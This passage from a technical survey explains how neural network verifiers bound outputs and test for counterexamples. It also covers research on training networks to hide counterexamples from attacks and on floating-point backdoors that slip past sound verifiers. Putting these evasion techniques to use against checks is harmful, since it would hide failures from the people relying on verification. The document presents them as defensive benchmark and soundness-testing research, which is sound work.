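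Conformal prediction uses a similar argument about ranks. Suppose a tool runs the network on N random inputs and records the highest output. If it draws one more input in the same way, each of the N + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one exceeds the recorded maximum with probability at most 1/(N + 1). A tool can also start with a rough prediction of the output range and use the same reasoning to calculate from the samples how much to widen it.

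The main methods of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first run a fixed number of simulations to look for counterexamples, then compute output ranges that cover every allowed input. In VNN-COMP 2025, NNV also included a mode based on conformal prediction. According to the developers' description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, this mode scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A "holds" verdict from it therefore applies to most inputs under the sampling distribution, and some of the remaining inputs may be counterexamples. The competition has no separate verdict for such a claim.

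### Proving bounds on the violation rate

Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, ProbabilityBounds, computes a lower and an upper limit on the rate without sampling. It starts with limits of 0 and 1, splits the box into pieces and uses proven output bounds to examine each piece. It adds a piece's probability to the lower limit if the bounds prove that every input in the piece is a counterexample, and subtracts it from the upper limit if they prove that every input is safe. It then splits the remaining pieces again, which moves the limits closer together. The true rate lies between the limits at every stage, with no confidence level attached, although Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors in the probability calculations to future work.

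ProbabilityBounds was compared with two other tools, ProVe_SLR and ε-ProVe, on property 2 of ACAS Xu with uniform inputs. ProVe_SLR computes the exact violation rate, and took between four and a half and twelve and a half hours per network on more powerful hardware. ε-ProVe computes an upper limit on that rate that is correct with a chosen probability, here 99.9 per cent.

| Tool | Group 4, network 3 | Group 4, network 9 | Group 5, network 8 |
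|---|---|---|---|
| ProbabilityBounds, after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| ProbabilityBounds, after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| ProbabilityBounds, after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| ProVe_SLR, exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| ε-ProVe, upper limit | 3.61% (65 seconds) | 0.73% (20 seconds) | 4.52% (57 seconds) |

On two of the three networks, ProbabilityBounds proved a tighter upper limit in ten seconds than ε-ProVe reached in about a minute. These networks are favourable examples for ProbabilityBounds, which was both faster and tighter in only 13 of the 36 cases in the full comparison.

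Bounds that hold with certainty take a lot of computation at these rates. About 220,000 independent samples would estimate a rate of 1.43 per cent to within 0.05 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, a much narrower range than ProbabilityBounds reached in an hour. After a minute on network 9 of the fourth group, its lower bound was still zero, so it had not yet shown that a counterexample exists. About 2,000 random samples would have found one with 95 per cent probability. Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that are certain to confidence intervals in high-risk applications, and an unlucky sample can't make their method's bounds wrong.

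Random samples can also help such a method without weakening its guarantee. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide where to split. Its tool samples a region to look for the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then cuts the region along that boundary with a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on single input variables. The tool counts a piece's probability only after CROWN, a bound-propagation method, proves that the piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Poor samples lead to poor cuts, which make the tool slower or its probability limits wider, but don't make those limits false.

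Li and colleagues also tested property 2 of ACAS Xu, but with normally distributed inputs, so their rates aren't comparable with those in the table. For network 6 of the first group, their tool took 47 seconds to prove that the violation rate is at most 1.53 per cent. ProbStar, an earlier tool, took 316 seconds to establish that the rate is between 0.28 and 6.63 per cent. A basic branch-and-bound method timed out after two hours on all nine networks they tested. That method always split the longest side of a box, though, which is less effective than the rule Boetius and colleagues use in their own experiments.

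A large number of inputs remains a serious obstacle. In tests by Li and colleagues on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the lower and upper limits ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points.

### Sampling inside the bound computation

Other tools use a sampled quantity in the argument itself, which makes the guarantee only probabilistic, even if the rest of the calculation is exact. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, verify that a network satisfies a property with at least a given probability, usually 95 per cent in their experiments. BaB-prob splits on the ReLU units instead of the input box. One branch covers the inputs for which a unit's value before the ReLU is negative, and the other covers the rest. In each branch, BaB-prob bounds the output above and below by linear functions of the input. It uses these bounds to compute a lower and an upper limit on the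 probability that the input belongs to the branch and satisfies the property. It adds up the limits over all branches and continues splitting until the totals are tight enough to decide whether the property holds with the required probability.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that this algorithm is sound and complete for ReLU networks. The proof assumes the algorithm can calculate exactly how likely a random input is to satisfy a set of linear conditions. This calculation is slow when the network has many inputs, so in the experiments they estimate the probabilities from random samples. The linear functions are still proven bounds, but the final verdicts are only statistical, with confidence above 99.99 per cent on nearly all problems.

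At that confidence, plain sampling is a strong alternative to BaB-prob. If a network's violation rate under the same noise is close to zero, 180 samples will probably contain no violations, which shows with 99.99 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, whatever the size of the network. BaB-prob has a clearer advantage when it can calculate the branch probabilities exactly, because its verdict is then a proof. That proof still allows up to 5 per cent of inputs, weighted by the noise distribution, to be counterexamples.

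Wang and Tsiotras also compared their method, BaB-prob, which splits the ReLU units, with that of Boetius and colleagues, which splits the input box. They used networks from VNN-COMP 2025 and normally distributed noise. On ACAS Xu, with five inputs, splitting the box settled 92 per cent of the problems and BaB-prob settled 48 per cent. On safeNLP, with 30 inputs, splitting the box settled 42 per cent and both versions of BaB-prob settled more than 99 per cent.

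PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, uses random samples to set a range for each hidden unit's value before the ReLU. Many formal verifiers first compute such ranges, then use them to enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. Narrower ranges give tighter lines and so a tighter bound on the output. The sampled ranges are narrower than proven ones, but they may also be narrower than the true ones.

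The absolute-value network shows what can go wrong. Its input runs from −2 to 3, and the earlier search sampled −1.9, 0.5 and 1.5. From these samples, the first hidden unit's value before the ReLU appears to lie between −1.9 and 1.5, and the second's between −1.5 and 1.9. The upper lines for the two units then add up to

(5.7 − 0.4x)/3.4,

which stays below 2 throughout the box. A verifier that trusted these ranges would report that the property "output below 2.5" holds, although the output is 3 at x = 3. Every step after the sampling is correct.

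PT-LiRPA uses far more than three samples, and Marzari and colleagues use statistical theory to limit the error. They begin with tolerance limits, a result by Wilks that extends the earlier argument about the largest of N values to both ends of a range. With a chosen confidence, at most a small share of inputs take a hidden unit outside its sampled range. But this doesn't limit how far outside the range those inputs take the unit, and a verifier needs a range that contains every value.

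Marzari and colleagues therefore add results from extreme value theory, which uses the highest and lowest sampled values to estimate how far beyond them the true extremes may lie. Such an estimate has to assume something about how the values thin out near their extremes, so its stated confidence is only as reliable as that assumption. Samples alone can't justify the assumption for every network, because a narrow spike in the output between sampled points can raise the true maximum without changing any sampled value.

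In experiments by Marzari and colleagues, PT-LiRPA certified robustness for values of ε up to 3.62 times as large as those formal verifiers certified, at a stated confidence of at least 99 per cent. It also returned answers on difficult VNN-COMP instances where formal verifiers returned none. Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to formal verification. Its guarantee is weaker, because the final bound on the output and any "verified" verdict based on it depend on sampled ranges and are therefore only probabilistic.

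## How a formal verifier rules out every input

A formal verifier calculates limits on a network's output that hold for the whole input box, including all the points that nobody has run. A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show how. Call the units a and b and the output y:

a = ReLU(x + 1), b = ReLU(x), y = a − b.

Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the property be that y is at least −0.25.

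Running the network at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives outputs of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The network's lowest output is 0, but these five runs don't prove it, because a network whose output drops below 0 between two of these points could give the same results.

Interval arithmetic starts from the limits of the box instead. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does a, while b lies between 0 and 1. The lowest a minus the highest b is −1, and the highest a minus the lowest b is 2, so y lies between −1 and 2. These limits hold for every x, but they leave room for outputs below −0.25, and the verdict is "unknown". Cutting the box at x = 0 settles the query:

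| Inputs | Range of a | Range of b | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

Every allowed input lies in one of the two pieces, and y is at least 0 in both, so the property holds.

The method is sound because no step can lose a possible value. If an operation's input ranges contain the true values, its output range contains the true result, and this holds at every step from the input box to the network's output. The argument assumes exact arithmetic, so a program has to round lower limits down and upper limits up to remain sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that rounding matters in practice, since leading verifiers that are sound in theory failed to bound the outputs of deployed networks with specially built backdoors.

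### Bounding units with straight lines

The range from −1 to 2 is too wide because interval arithmetic ignores that a and b depend on the same x. An output of −1 would need a = 0, which happens only at x = −1, and b = 1, which happens only at x = 1. CROWN and related methods avoid much of this extra width by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants.

Suppose a unit's value before the ReLU, z, lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most zero, it always returns zero. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

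αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so a is exactly x + 1. Unit b is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so b is at most (x + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2,

which is at least 0 throughout the box. The lines prove the property without any splitting.

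The lower line for b gives the upper limit y ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x. With α = 0 the limit is 2, and with α = 1 it is 1, the true maximum. α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent. Attacks use the same kind of optimisation, but a poor result in α-CROWN only loosens the bound, because every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

In a deeper network, the verifier combines the lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the inputs that bounds the output. A single gradient step reaches the lowest or highest value of a linear function over a box. The lines are valid only if z always lies between l and u. PT-LiRPA estimates these ranges by sampling, so its verdicts are probabilistic.

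Other verifiers propagate shapes rather than pairs of lines. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, while nnenum and NNV use star sets, according to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. Both shapes can record how several values depend on one another, so they also avoid some of the precision loss of interval arithmetic.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can fail too. Widen the box in the example so that x ranges from −2 to 1. The lowest output is still 0, but now both units are unstable. The lines give a ≥ α(x + 1) and b ≤ (x + 2)/3, so

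y ≥ α(x + 1) − (x + 2)/3.

The right-hand side is −α at x = −2 and 2α − 1 at x = 1. The smaller of these two values is largest when α = 1/3, where both are −1/3, so no choice of slope proves that y is at least −0.25.

The verifier can now split the query on unit a. If x + 1 is negative, a and b are both zero, so y is zero. If x + 1 is zero or more, x lies between −1 and 1, where the lines already show that the property holds. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds on the wider box.

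Branch and bound repeats this as often as necessary. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, describe the standard version for ReLU networks:

1. Take a subproblem from the queue, starting with the whole query, and compute bounds for it.
2. If the bounds prove the property, the subproblem is finished.
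3. If they don't, take the input at which the approximation breaks the property and run the real network on it. If the network breaks the property too, return "violated".
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and add two subproblems to the queue, one where its z is negative and one where it isn't.
5. When the queue is empty, return "holds".

On the wider box, a solver that uses the exact lower limits on a (a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x + 1) also finds a minimum of −1/3, at x = −1. The network's real output there is 0, so this is a false alarm and the algorithm goes on to split.

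Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete. It is sound because the bounds are valid and the finished subproblems together cover every case. It is complete because a network has finitely many units, so the algorithm can eventually split on all of them. Each remaining subproblem is then linear, and an exact solver either finds a real counterexample or proves that there is none.

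A split helps only if the bounding method uses the condition that the split adds. For a unit deep in the network, this condition links many inputs, so it doesn't simply shrink the box. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in 2025 and 2026, uses the β-CROWN algorithm to build these conditions into the bounds. In 2025, its developers added a technique that removes parts of a subproblem already shown to contain no counterexample. They report, in a description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, that this can cut problem size and running time by more than half for one family of control networks.

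### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the input box itself, as in the first proof. This needs no special treatment of ReLUs and works well when the network has few inputs. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and ReLU units on larger ones.

Input splitting alone can also run forever if the output lies exactly on the limit that the property sets. In the example, y is exactly 1 for every x from 0 to 1, so the property "y is at most 1" holds with no margin. On a piece of width w in this region, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1 + w. This stays above 1 however narrow the pieces become, so the verdict stays "unknown". Straight-line bounds prove the same property immediately, as the calculation with α = 1 showed. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), which covers the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides the input set, describes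 the same problem on regions at a decision boundary, where the underlying verifier may return "unknown" again and again.

The direction of the cut also matters. Earlier methods cut the range of one input variable at a time, which gives smaller boxes. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut along arbitrary flat surfaces, such as x₁ + x₂ = 1. A ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a flat surface, so one such cut can separate the two cases exactly. Cuts parallel to the sides of the box can only approximate a slanted boundary, using many small boxes.

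### Exact encodings

Another approach translates the whole query into conditions for a general-purpose solver, without any approximation. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two linear cases: either z is at least zero and the unit's value is z, or z is negative and the value is zero. An SMT solver, which combines logical choices with arithmetic, then looks for an input that meets all the conditions and breaks the property. For the example on the wider box, two units give four combinations:

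| a | b | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −2 to −1 | 0 |
| On | Off | −1 to 0 | x + 1 |
| On | On | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | None | None |

No combination allows an output below −0.25, so the conditions have no solution and the property holds.

A mixed-integer solver handles the same choice with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For unit b, the conditions are

b ≥ 0, b ≥ x, b ≤ d, b ≤ x + 2(1 − d).

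The conditions force b to equal x if d is 1 and zero if d is 0. Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting d take fractional values, which makes the problem linear. The conditions then allow b to be as large as (x + 2)/3, the same upper line as before. If solving the linear problem doesn't settle the query, the solver branches on d, so this is again branch and bound. The numbers 1 and 2 in the conditions come from the limits on x, and tighter limits make the linear problem tighter. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN therefore computes limits for the hidden units with α-CROWN and passes them to a mixed-integer solver.

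If the solver is correct, both encodings are sound and complete because their solutions are exactly the counterexamples. NNV can also use an exact analysis to construct the complete set of counterexamples, rather than only return a verdict.

Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, is designed to avoid most of the case distinctions. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear conditions, and gives each ReLU two variables, one for its value before the function and one for its value after. The solver starts with values that may break some of the conditions, including the link between the two variables, and repairs them step by step. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. The simplex method can also prove that no solution exists, when a variable lies outside its limits and none of the variables that determine it can move any further in the direction that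 would bring it back within them.

PeregriNN, the verifier that begins with polytope sampling, combines case distinctions with a looser encoding. Khedr and colleagues let each undecided unit take any value that is at least zero and at least z. This allows every value the network can produce and some it can't, so if the loosened problem has no solution, the real one has none either. If the loosened problem has a solution, PeregriNN measures how far each unit's value exceeds its z. In the earliest layer with undecided units, it then fixes the unit with the largest excess as on or off.

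In the example, that unit is b. If b is on, it equals x, and a is at least x + 1, so y is at least 1. If b is off, it is zero, and a is at least zero, so y is at least zero. The property holds in both cases, so the proof is finished after one split. On robustness queries for MNIST, PeregriNN was on average between 1.25 and 1.85 times as fast as four other complete verifiers, and it proved between 20 and 65 per cent more properties.

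### What completeness costs

A network with n ReLU units has 2ⁿ possible combinations of on and off units. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues report that plain case-by-case encodings came close to the worst case of checking every combination in practice, so those encodings worked only on very small networks. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 units.

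No known method avoids the exponential worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Here, the solution is a counterexample. No equally quick check is known for "holds" verdicts. If every true property had a short proof that was quick to check, NP would equal another class called coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Some networks may therefore be safe even though no short proof of their safety exists.

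Real queries are often much easier than the worst case. In the experiments with Reluplex, many ReLUs never had to be split into cases, which reduced the search space by a factor of ten or more. Having few inputs also helps. A layer of 50 units has about 10¹⁵ combinations of on and off, but if the layer has only five inputs, geometry limits the number that can occur to about 2.4 million. The small example also has an impossible combination, since a can't be off while b is on.

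In practice, a time limit can stop a complete verifier before it reaches an answer. In the 2026 competition, the time limits for the 186 ACAS Xu instances totaled six hours, an average of just under two minutes each.

### Searching before proving

Many verifiers run a quick search for counterexamples first, because trying to prove a property that has one is wasted effort. NNV starts with simulations. If they find no counterexample, it computes a loose outer approximation of the outputs, then a tighter one, and finally, where possible, the exact set, stopping when it has proved the property or run out of time. PeregriNN uses uniform samples for the same purpose, and Zhang and colleagues ran NeuralSAT with a random attack that removes easy violations at the start. Agate instead runs its attack and its branch-and-bound proof at the same time.

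In these procedures, a failed search only triggers the proof stage and never replaces it. SuperSimple, for example, returns "unknown" if its PGD attack fails and neither CROWN nor α-CROWN then proves the property. Without the search, such a verifier's proofs would be just as valid, but the verifier would find many counterexamples more slowly or not at all. The exceptions are tools whose "holds" verdict depends on samples, such as SobolBox and NNV in its conformal mode.

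### Searching inside the proof

Branch and bound can also guide the search for counterexamples. The standard algorithm takes subproblems in the order in which it created them, even if some look much more likely to contain a counterexample than others. Zhang and colleagues built a verifier called Oliva that ranks them by a score:

λ × depth/K + (1 − λ) × p/p_min.

The depth is the number of splits that produced the subproblem, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The bound p is negative when the approximation breaks the property, and dividing it by its lowest value, p_min, puts it on a common scale. A strongly negative bound suggests a violation. Each split removes some of the approximation, so a negative bound after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm. Both terms have equal weight, but depth usually contributes little. After ten splits in a network with 3,172 ReLUs, depth/K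 is about 0.003.

In a small example network with two inputs, the first bound is −2.1, and splitting gives two subproblems with bounds of −1.8 and −2. The standard algorithm splits the −1.8 subproblem first, finds no counterexample there, and examines seven subproblems in total before it reaches one. Oliva splits the −2 subproblem first and examines five.

This greedy version can spend a long time in a branch that only looks promising. A second version uses an idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some apparently worse choices early on. At each fork, it picks a branch at random with probability exp(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between the two scores, and otherwise takes the branch with the higher score. T starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent each round, so random choices become rarer.

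Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 690 robustness queries for five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The greedy version settled 539 queries and the annealing version 510. Their baseline, which uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing units but the standard order, settled 276. NeuralSAT settled 343 and α,β-CROWN 307. The comparison with the baseline is more informative than those with the other two tools because it isolates the effect of the order. The researchers ran all the tests on an eight-core processor, but α,β-CROWN's bound computations are designed for GPUs.

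Oliva was up to 81 times as fast as the baseline, but the median speed-up was about 2.2 times. On the two MNIST networks, the medians were between 1.04 and 1.17. The researchers expected a different order to do little harm when it didn't help, but in the worst case the greedy version took about 50 times as long as the baseline. The gains were largest on violated properties, which makes sense because one counterexample ends the search, while a property that holds requires a proof for every branch, whatever the order.

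Unlike an attack, Oliva's search can end in a proof, because branch and bound has only finitely many subproblems to settle.

### Running the network to check the bounds

A single sample can show that a verifier's bounds are wrong, although sampling can't prove them correct. If a verifier computes bounds of 0 and 1 for an output, but running the network on an allowed input gives 1.5, the bounds are wrong, and the verifier has a bug unless rounding could explain the difference. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales whose team includes two of Oliva's designers, has this check built in. According to its developers, whose description Ladner and colleagues reproduce, ACT compares sampled runs of the network with its computed bounds to detect unsoundness in the implementation.

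The developers of VeRAPAk use tests in a similar way. They proved properties of its partitioning engine in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The proof covers an idealised model with exact real numbers, but the tool is a Python program that rounds. They therefore use a fuzzer, which generates test cases automatically, to look for inputs on which the program and the model behave differently. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* presents this as a way to increase confidence in the program, not as part of the proof.

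Such checks can miss errors, as any other search can. Suppose a programmer gets interval subtraction wrong, so that the verifier subtracts the lowest value from the lowest and the highest from the highest. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which returns its input, with x from −3 to 3, both units range from 0 to 3. The faulty rule gives an output range of 0 to 0, and almost any run exposes the bug. For the network y = a − b with x from −1 to 1, the faulty rule gives a range of 0 to 1, which happens to be the true range, so no number of runs on this query would reveal the mistake.

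## Testing the testers: hidden counterexamples and wrong proofs

When one tool returns "holds" and no other tool finds a counterexample, the property may be true, or the first tool may be wrong and the others may have missed a counterexample. The competition's results look the same either way, because a "holds" verdict stands until somebody produces a counterexample.

For the 2023 verification competition, the α,β-CROWN team contributed robustness queries for vision transformers, after using PGD to remove images with easily found counterexamples. No entrant found a counterexample to any of the remaining queries, and Marabou, a verifier that combines case splits with linear programming, returned "holds" on all of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

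Removing easy counterexamples makes a benchmark harder, but it also removes evidence that could contradict a wrong proof. The designers of a CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose description Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, therefore kept some pictures with known counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the total. But if a verifier's opening attack finds a counterexample, the proof stage never runs, and any fault in it goes undetected. Testing the proof stage requires queries with counterexamples that the tester knows but the attack cannot find. The SAT ReLU benchmark derives these from logical formulas, while Zhou and colleagues created them by training networks.

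### Training a network to hide a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues generated random points, gave each a random label, and drew a box around each one extending ε in every direction, with ε either 0.2 or 0.5. In half the boxes, they picked a random spot near a corner, at least 98 per cent of ε away from the centre in every input dimension. They then trained the network to give the wrong label at that spot and the right label everywhere else in the box.

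The training minimises the sum of two penalties. The penalty at the planted point is

max(0, score of the right label − score of the wrong label + 0.01),

which drops to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. A standard penalty would keep widening the lead, and the researchers found that a wide lead makes the counterexample easier to attack. The other penalty comes from adversarial training. In every round, PGD looks for the worst inputs in each box, and the training corrects the network's answers there. Correcting only the newest inputs tended to undo earlier corrections, so the researchers kept the inputs from the last 300 rounds.

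Both refinements helped keep the planted counterexamples hidden. In tests on one small convolutional architecture with both in place, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of 10 stayed hidden, depending on ε and the number of inputs. Without the 0.01 cap, the average was between 0 and 1.2, and when the training used only the newest inputs, none stayed hidden.

The benchmark has 26 networks with nine architectures, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The networks have 10, 25 or 75 inputs, far fewer than the number of pixels in an MNIST picture. Each network comes with ten boxes that contain a planted counterexample and ten ordinary boxes, so that developers can't assume every query is violated.

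To check that the counterexamples were hidden, Zhou and colleagues ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or up to five million steps per box, and AutoAttack, a package that combines several attacks. All 260 planted points were genuine counterexamples, but the attacks found a counterexample in only 54 of the 260 boxes, which the researchers dropped, keeping the other 206. The attacks also found no counterexamples in the 260 ordinary boxes. In total, they found none in 466 boxes, at least 206 of which contained one.

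The planted points lie extremely close to inputs that the network labels correctly. On two of the networks, the average distances were about 0.0003 and 0.0007, in boxes that extend 0.5 and 0.2 from their centres. The planted points resemble the spike in the earlier proof, except that they were produced by training rather than by adding units by hand.

Training can therefore hide counterexamples from a strong search. But Zhou and colleagues trained these networks specifically to resist PGD, so the figure of 206 out of 260 is not the rate at which strong attacks fail on ordinary networks. Simpler versions of the same training hid few counterexamples or none. The experiment also can't show how often ordinary training hides a counterexample by accident, because nobody knows which of the 260 ordinary boxes contain one, except where a verifier has proved that there are none. The result matters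 most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust, because whoever controls the training can hide a failure from standard attacks.

### The false "holds" verdicts

Zhou and colleagues then gave the 206 queries to four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes each, and Marabou in two versions. Every "holds" verdict on these queries is wrong.

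| Verifier | False "holds" verdicts | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting hidden units | 10 | Two networks with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | The same two networks |
| NeuralSAT, splitting hidden units | 10 | The same two networks |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | The same two networks |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Two vision transformers and one network with tanh units |
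| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | Transformers not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | Transformers not supported |

A single bug explains the first four rows. An average-pooling layer slides a window across a grid of numbers and outputs the average at each position. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. The window moves by a different distance in these networks, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers sent them the test cases.

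On one of the networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both returned "holds" on the same nine queries. Because both relied on the same faulty code, their agreement didn't add the evidence that a second verifier normally would. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

The verifiers found counterexamples to fewer than half of the 206 queries. Most verdicts were inconclusive. Even on the ordinary boxes, where a proof may be possible, α,β-CROWN's better mode proved only 45 per cent of the queries for the simplest convolutional networks.

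A verifier that passes this benchmark may still have serious bugs, just as a network that passes tests on examples may still have counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues introduced a bug into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that discarded a random share of new subproblems, then tested both tools on four networks. No false "holds" verdict appeared until the share reached between 38 and 45 per cent, depending on the network and the tool. This is probably because each split creates two subproblems, so if the verifier discards fewer than half of them, the queue tends to keep growing until time runs out, before the verifier reaches a verdict that could expose the bug.

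The competition adopted a version of SoundnessBench in 2025. Every query in this version has a counterexample, and the published description states this. A developer who knows this could suppress "holds" verdicts on the benchmark. The original included ordinary boxes that were meant to prevent this.

### Networks that are safe by construction

To test whether a verifier raises false alarms, or how hard a proof it can complete, a benchmark needs properties that are known to hold, not just violated ones. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, which generates networks that are safe for a reason a person can check but that may be hard for a verifier to find.

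One construction uses pairs of units that can't both be zero. For an input x between −1 and 1, one such pair is ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x). Before the ReLU, the two values always add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. If the correct label's score is the larger of the two units and every other label scores zero, the network always predicts the correct label. But each unit is zero for some inputs in this range, so a verifier that bounds them separately has to allow for both being zero at once. The full construction combines up to 128 such pairs and takes the lowest of their scores.

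Several other constructions also exploit facts that bounding methods tend to lose:

- The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative when b is greater than c. A convolutional network adds up many such differences, and separate bounds on the two units can make the total look negative.
- The first layers map every input in the box to the same point. The layers after them can be as complicated as the designer likes, because their input never changes.
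- Each layer shrinks the distance between any two inputs by a fixed factor, so the output can barely change across the box. This is the Lipschitz argument from the discussion of sampling, with a constant that the designer has built in.
- A mixed-integer solver computes the smallest ε at which the label can change. The query then uses a slightly smaller ε, such as 99.9 per cent of that value.

Some labels are more certain than others. Of the 225 queries, 172 have labels that rest on a mathematical argument, and 31 have labels that depend on the mixed-integer solver's numerical answer. The other 22 use networks that compute polynomials, where safety requires that the boundary between the two classes never enter the box. Troxell and colleagues checked this by running the optimiser L-BFGS-B from 50 random starting points and keeping the query if no run found a point on the boundary. Those 22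 labels therefore rest on a failed search, although the networks are described as provably robust.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on all 225 queries, with a limit of 600 seconds each:

| Verifier | "Holds" | "Violated" | Timeout or "unknown" | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
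| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

If the labels are right, all eight "violated" verdicts are wrong. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances. When ε is 99.9 per cent of the critical value, the wrong class's score can come so close to the correct class's that a small tolerance in the solver can change the verdict. A false "violated" verdict is relatively harmless, because running the network on the reported input exposes it.

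These queries can't reveal a false "holds" verdict, because "holds" is always the right answer. Troxell and colleagues found the most serious bug in a separate test, where they set ε above the critical value so that a counterexample had to exist. One verifier, whose name they withheld for anonymous review, still returned "holds" on these queries.

The bug was in how the verifier handled "or". A robustness query is violated if the network can assign any wrong label, so the verifier has to check each one. One of its routines did so but appeared to return only the last result. For a picture of a seven, it might find an input that the network labels as a three, then establish that no input is labelled as a nine, and report that the property holds. The error occurred only when a particular preliminary step was switched on and the last label checked was one the network could not assign. The developers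 accepted a fix under which the routine returns "holds" only after ruling out every wrong label.

### The network in the proof and the network that runs

Even a verifier without such bugs can prove something about a network that differs from the one that actually runs. Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step.

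In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore changes nothing, and the order of a sum can matter:

1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 2,
16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0.

In 64-bit arithmetic, both sums give 2. Software often sets the order of addition itself, depending on the processor, the library and how many inputs it handles at once.

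In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic with careful rounding is not enough for practical soundness. Its bounds contain the result for the order of operations the verifier follows, but another order can give a result outside them.

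To show that this can matter, the researchers added sums like those above to an MNIST classifier and used the results to trigger a backdoor. One such network labelled 98.11 per cent of test pictures correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but 0.11 per cent when the same processor handled one at a time, using the same library and weights.

They then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers. All ten caught the easiest of the backdoors that depend on the order of additions, because ordinary bounds happened to include the harmful result. All ten missed the hardest of these, as well as a backdoor that depends on whether the network runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The hardest order-dependent backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but some permissible order would activate it.

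Exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not solve this problem, because the proof would still be about the real-number network. A verifier could be practically sound if the deployed program always used a known precision and order of operations, and the verifier followed the same steps. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity don't offer a tool that does this. In a network without such a backdoor, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, so a property that holds by a wide margin will probably still hold after rounding, though a proof about real numbers doesn't guarantee it.

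### Rounding inside the verifier

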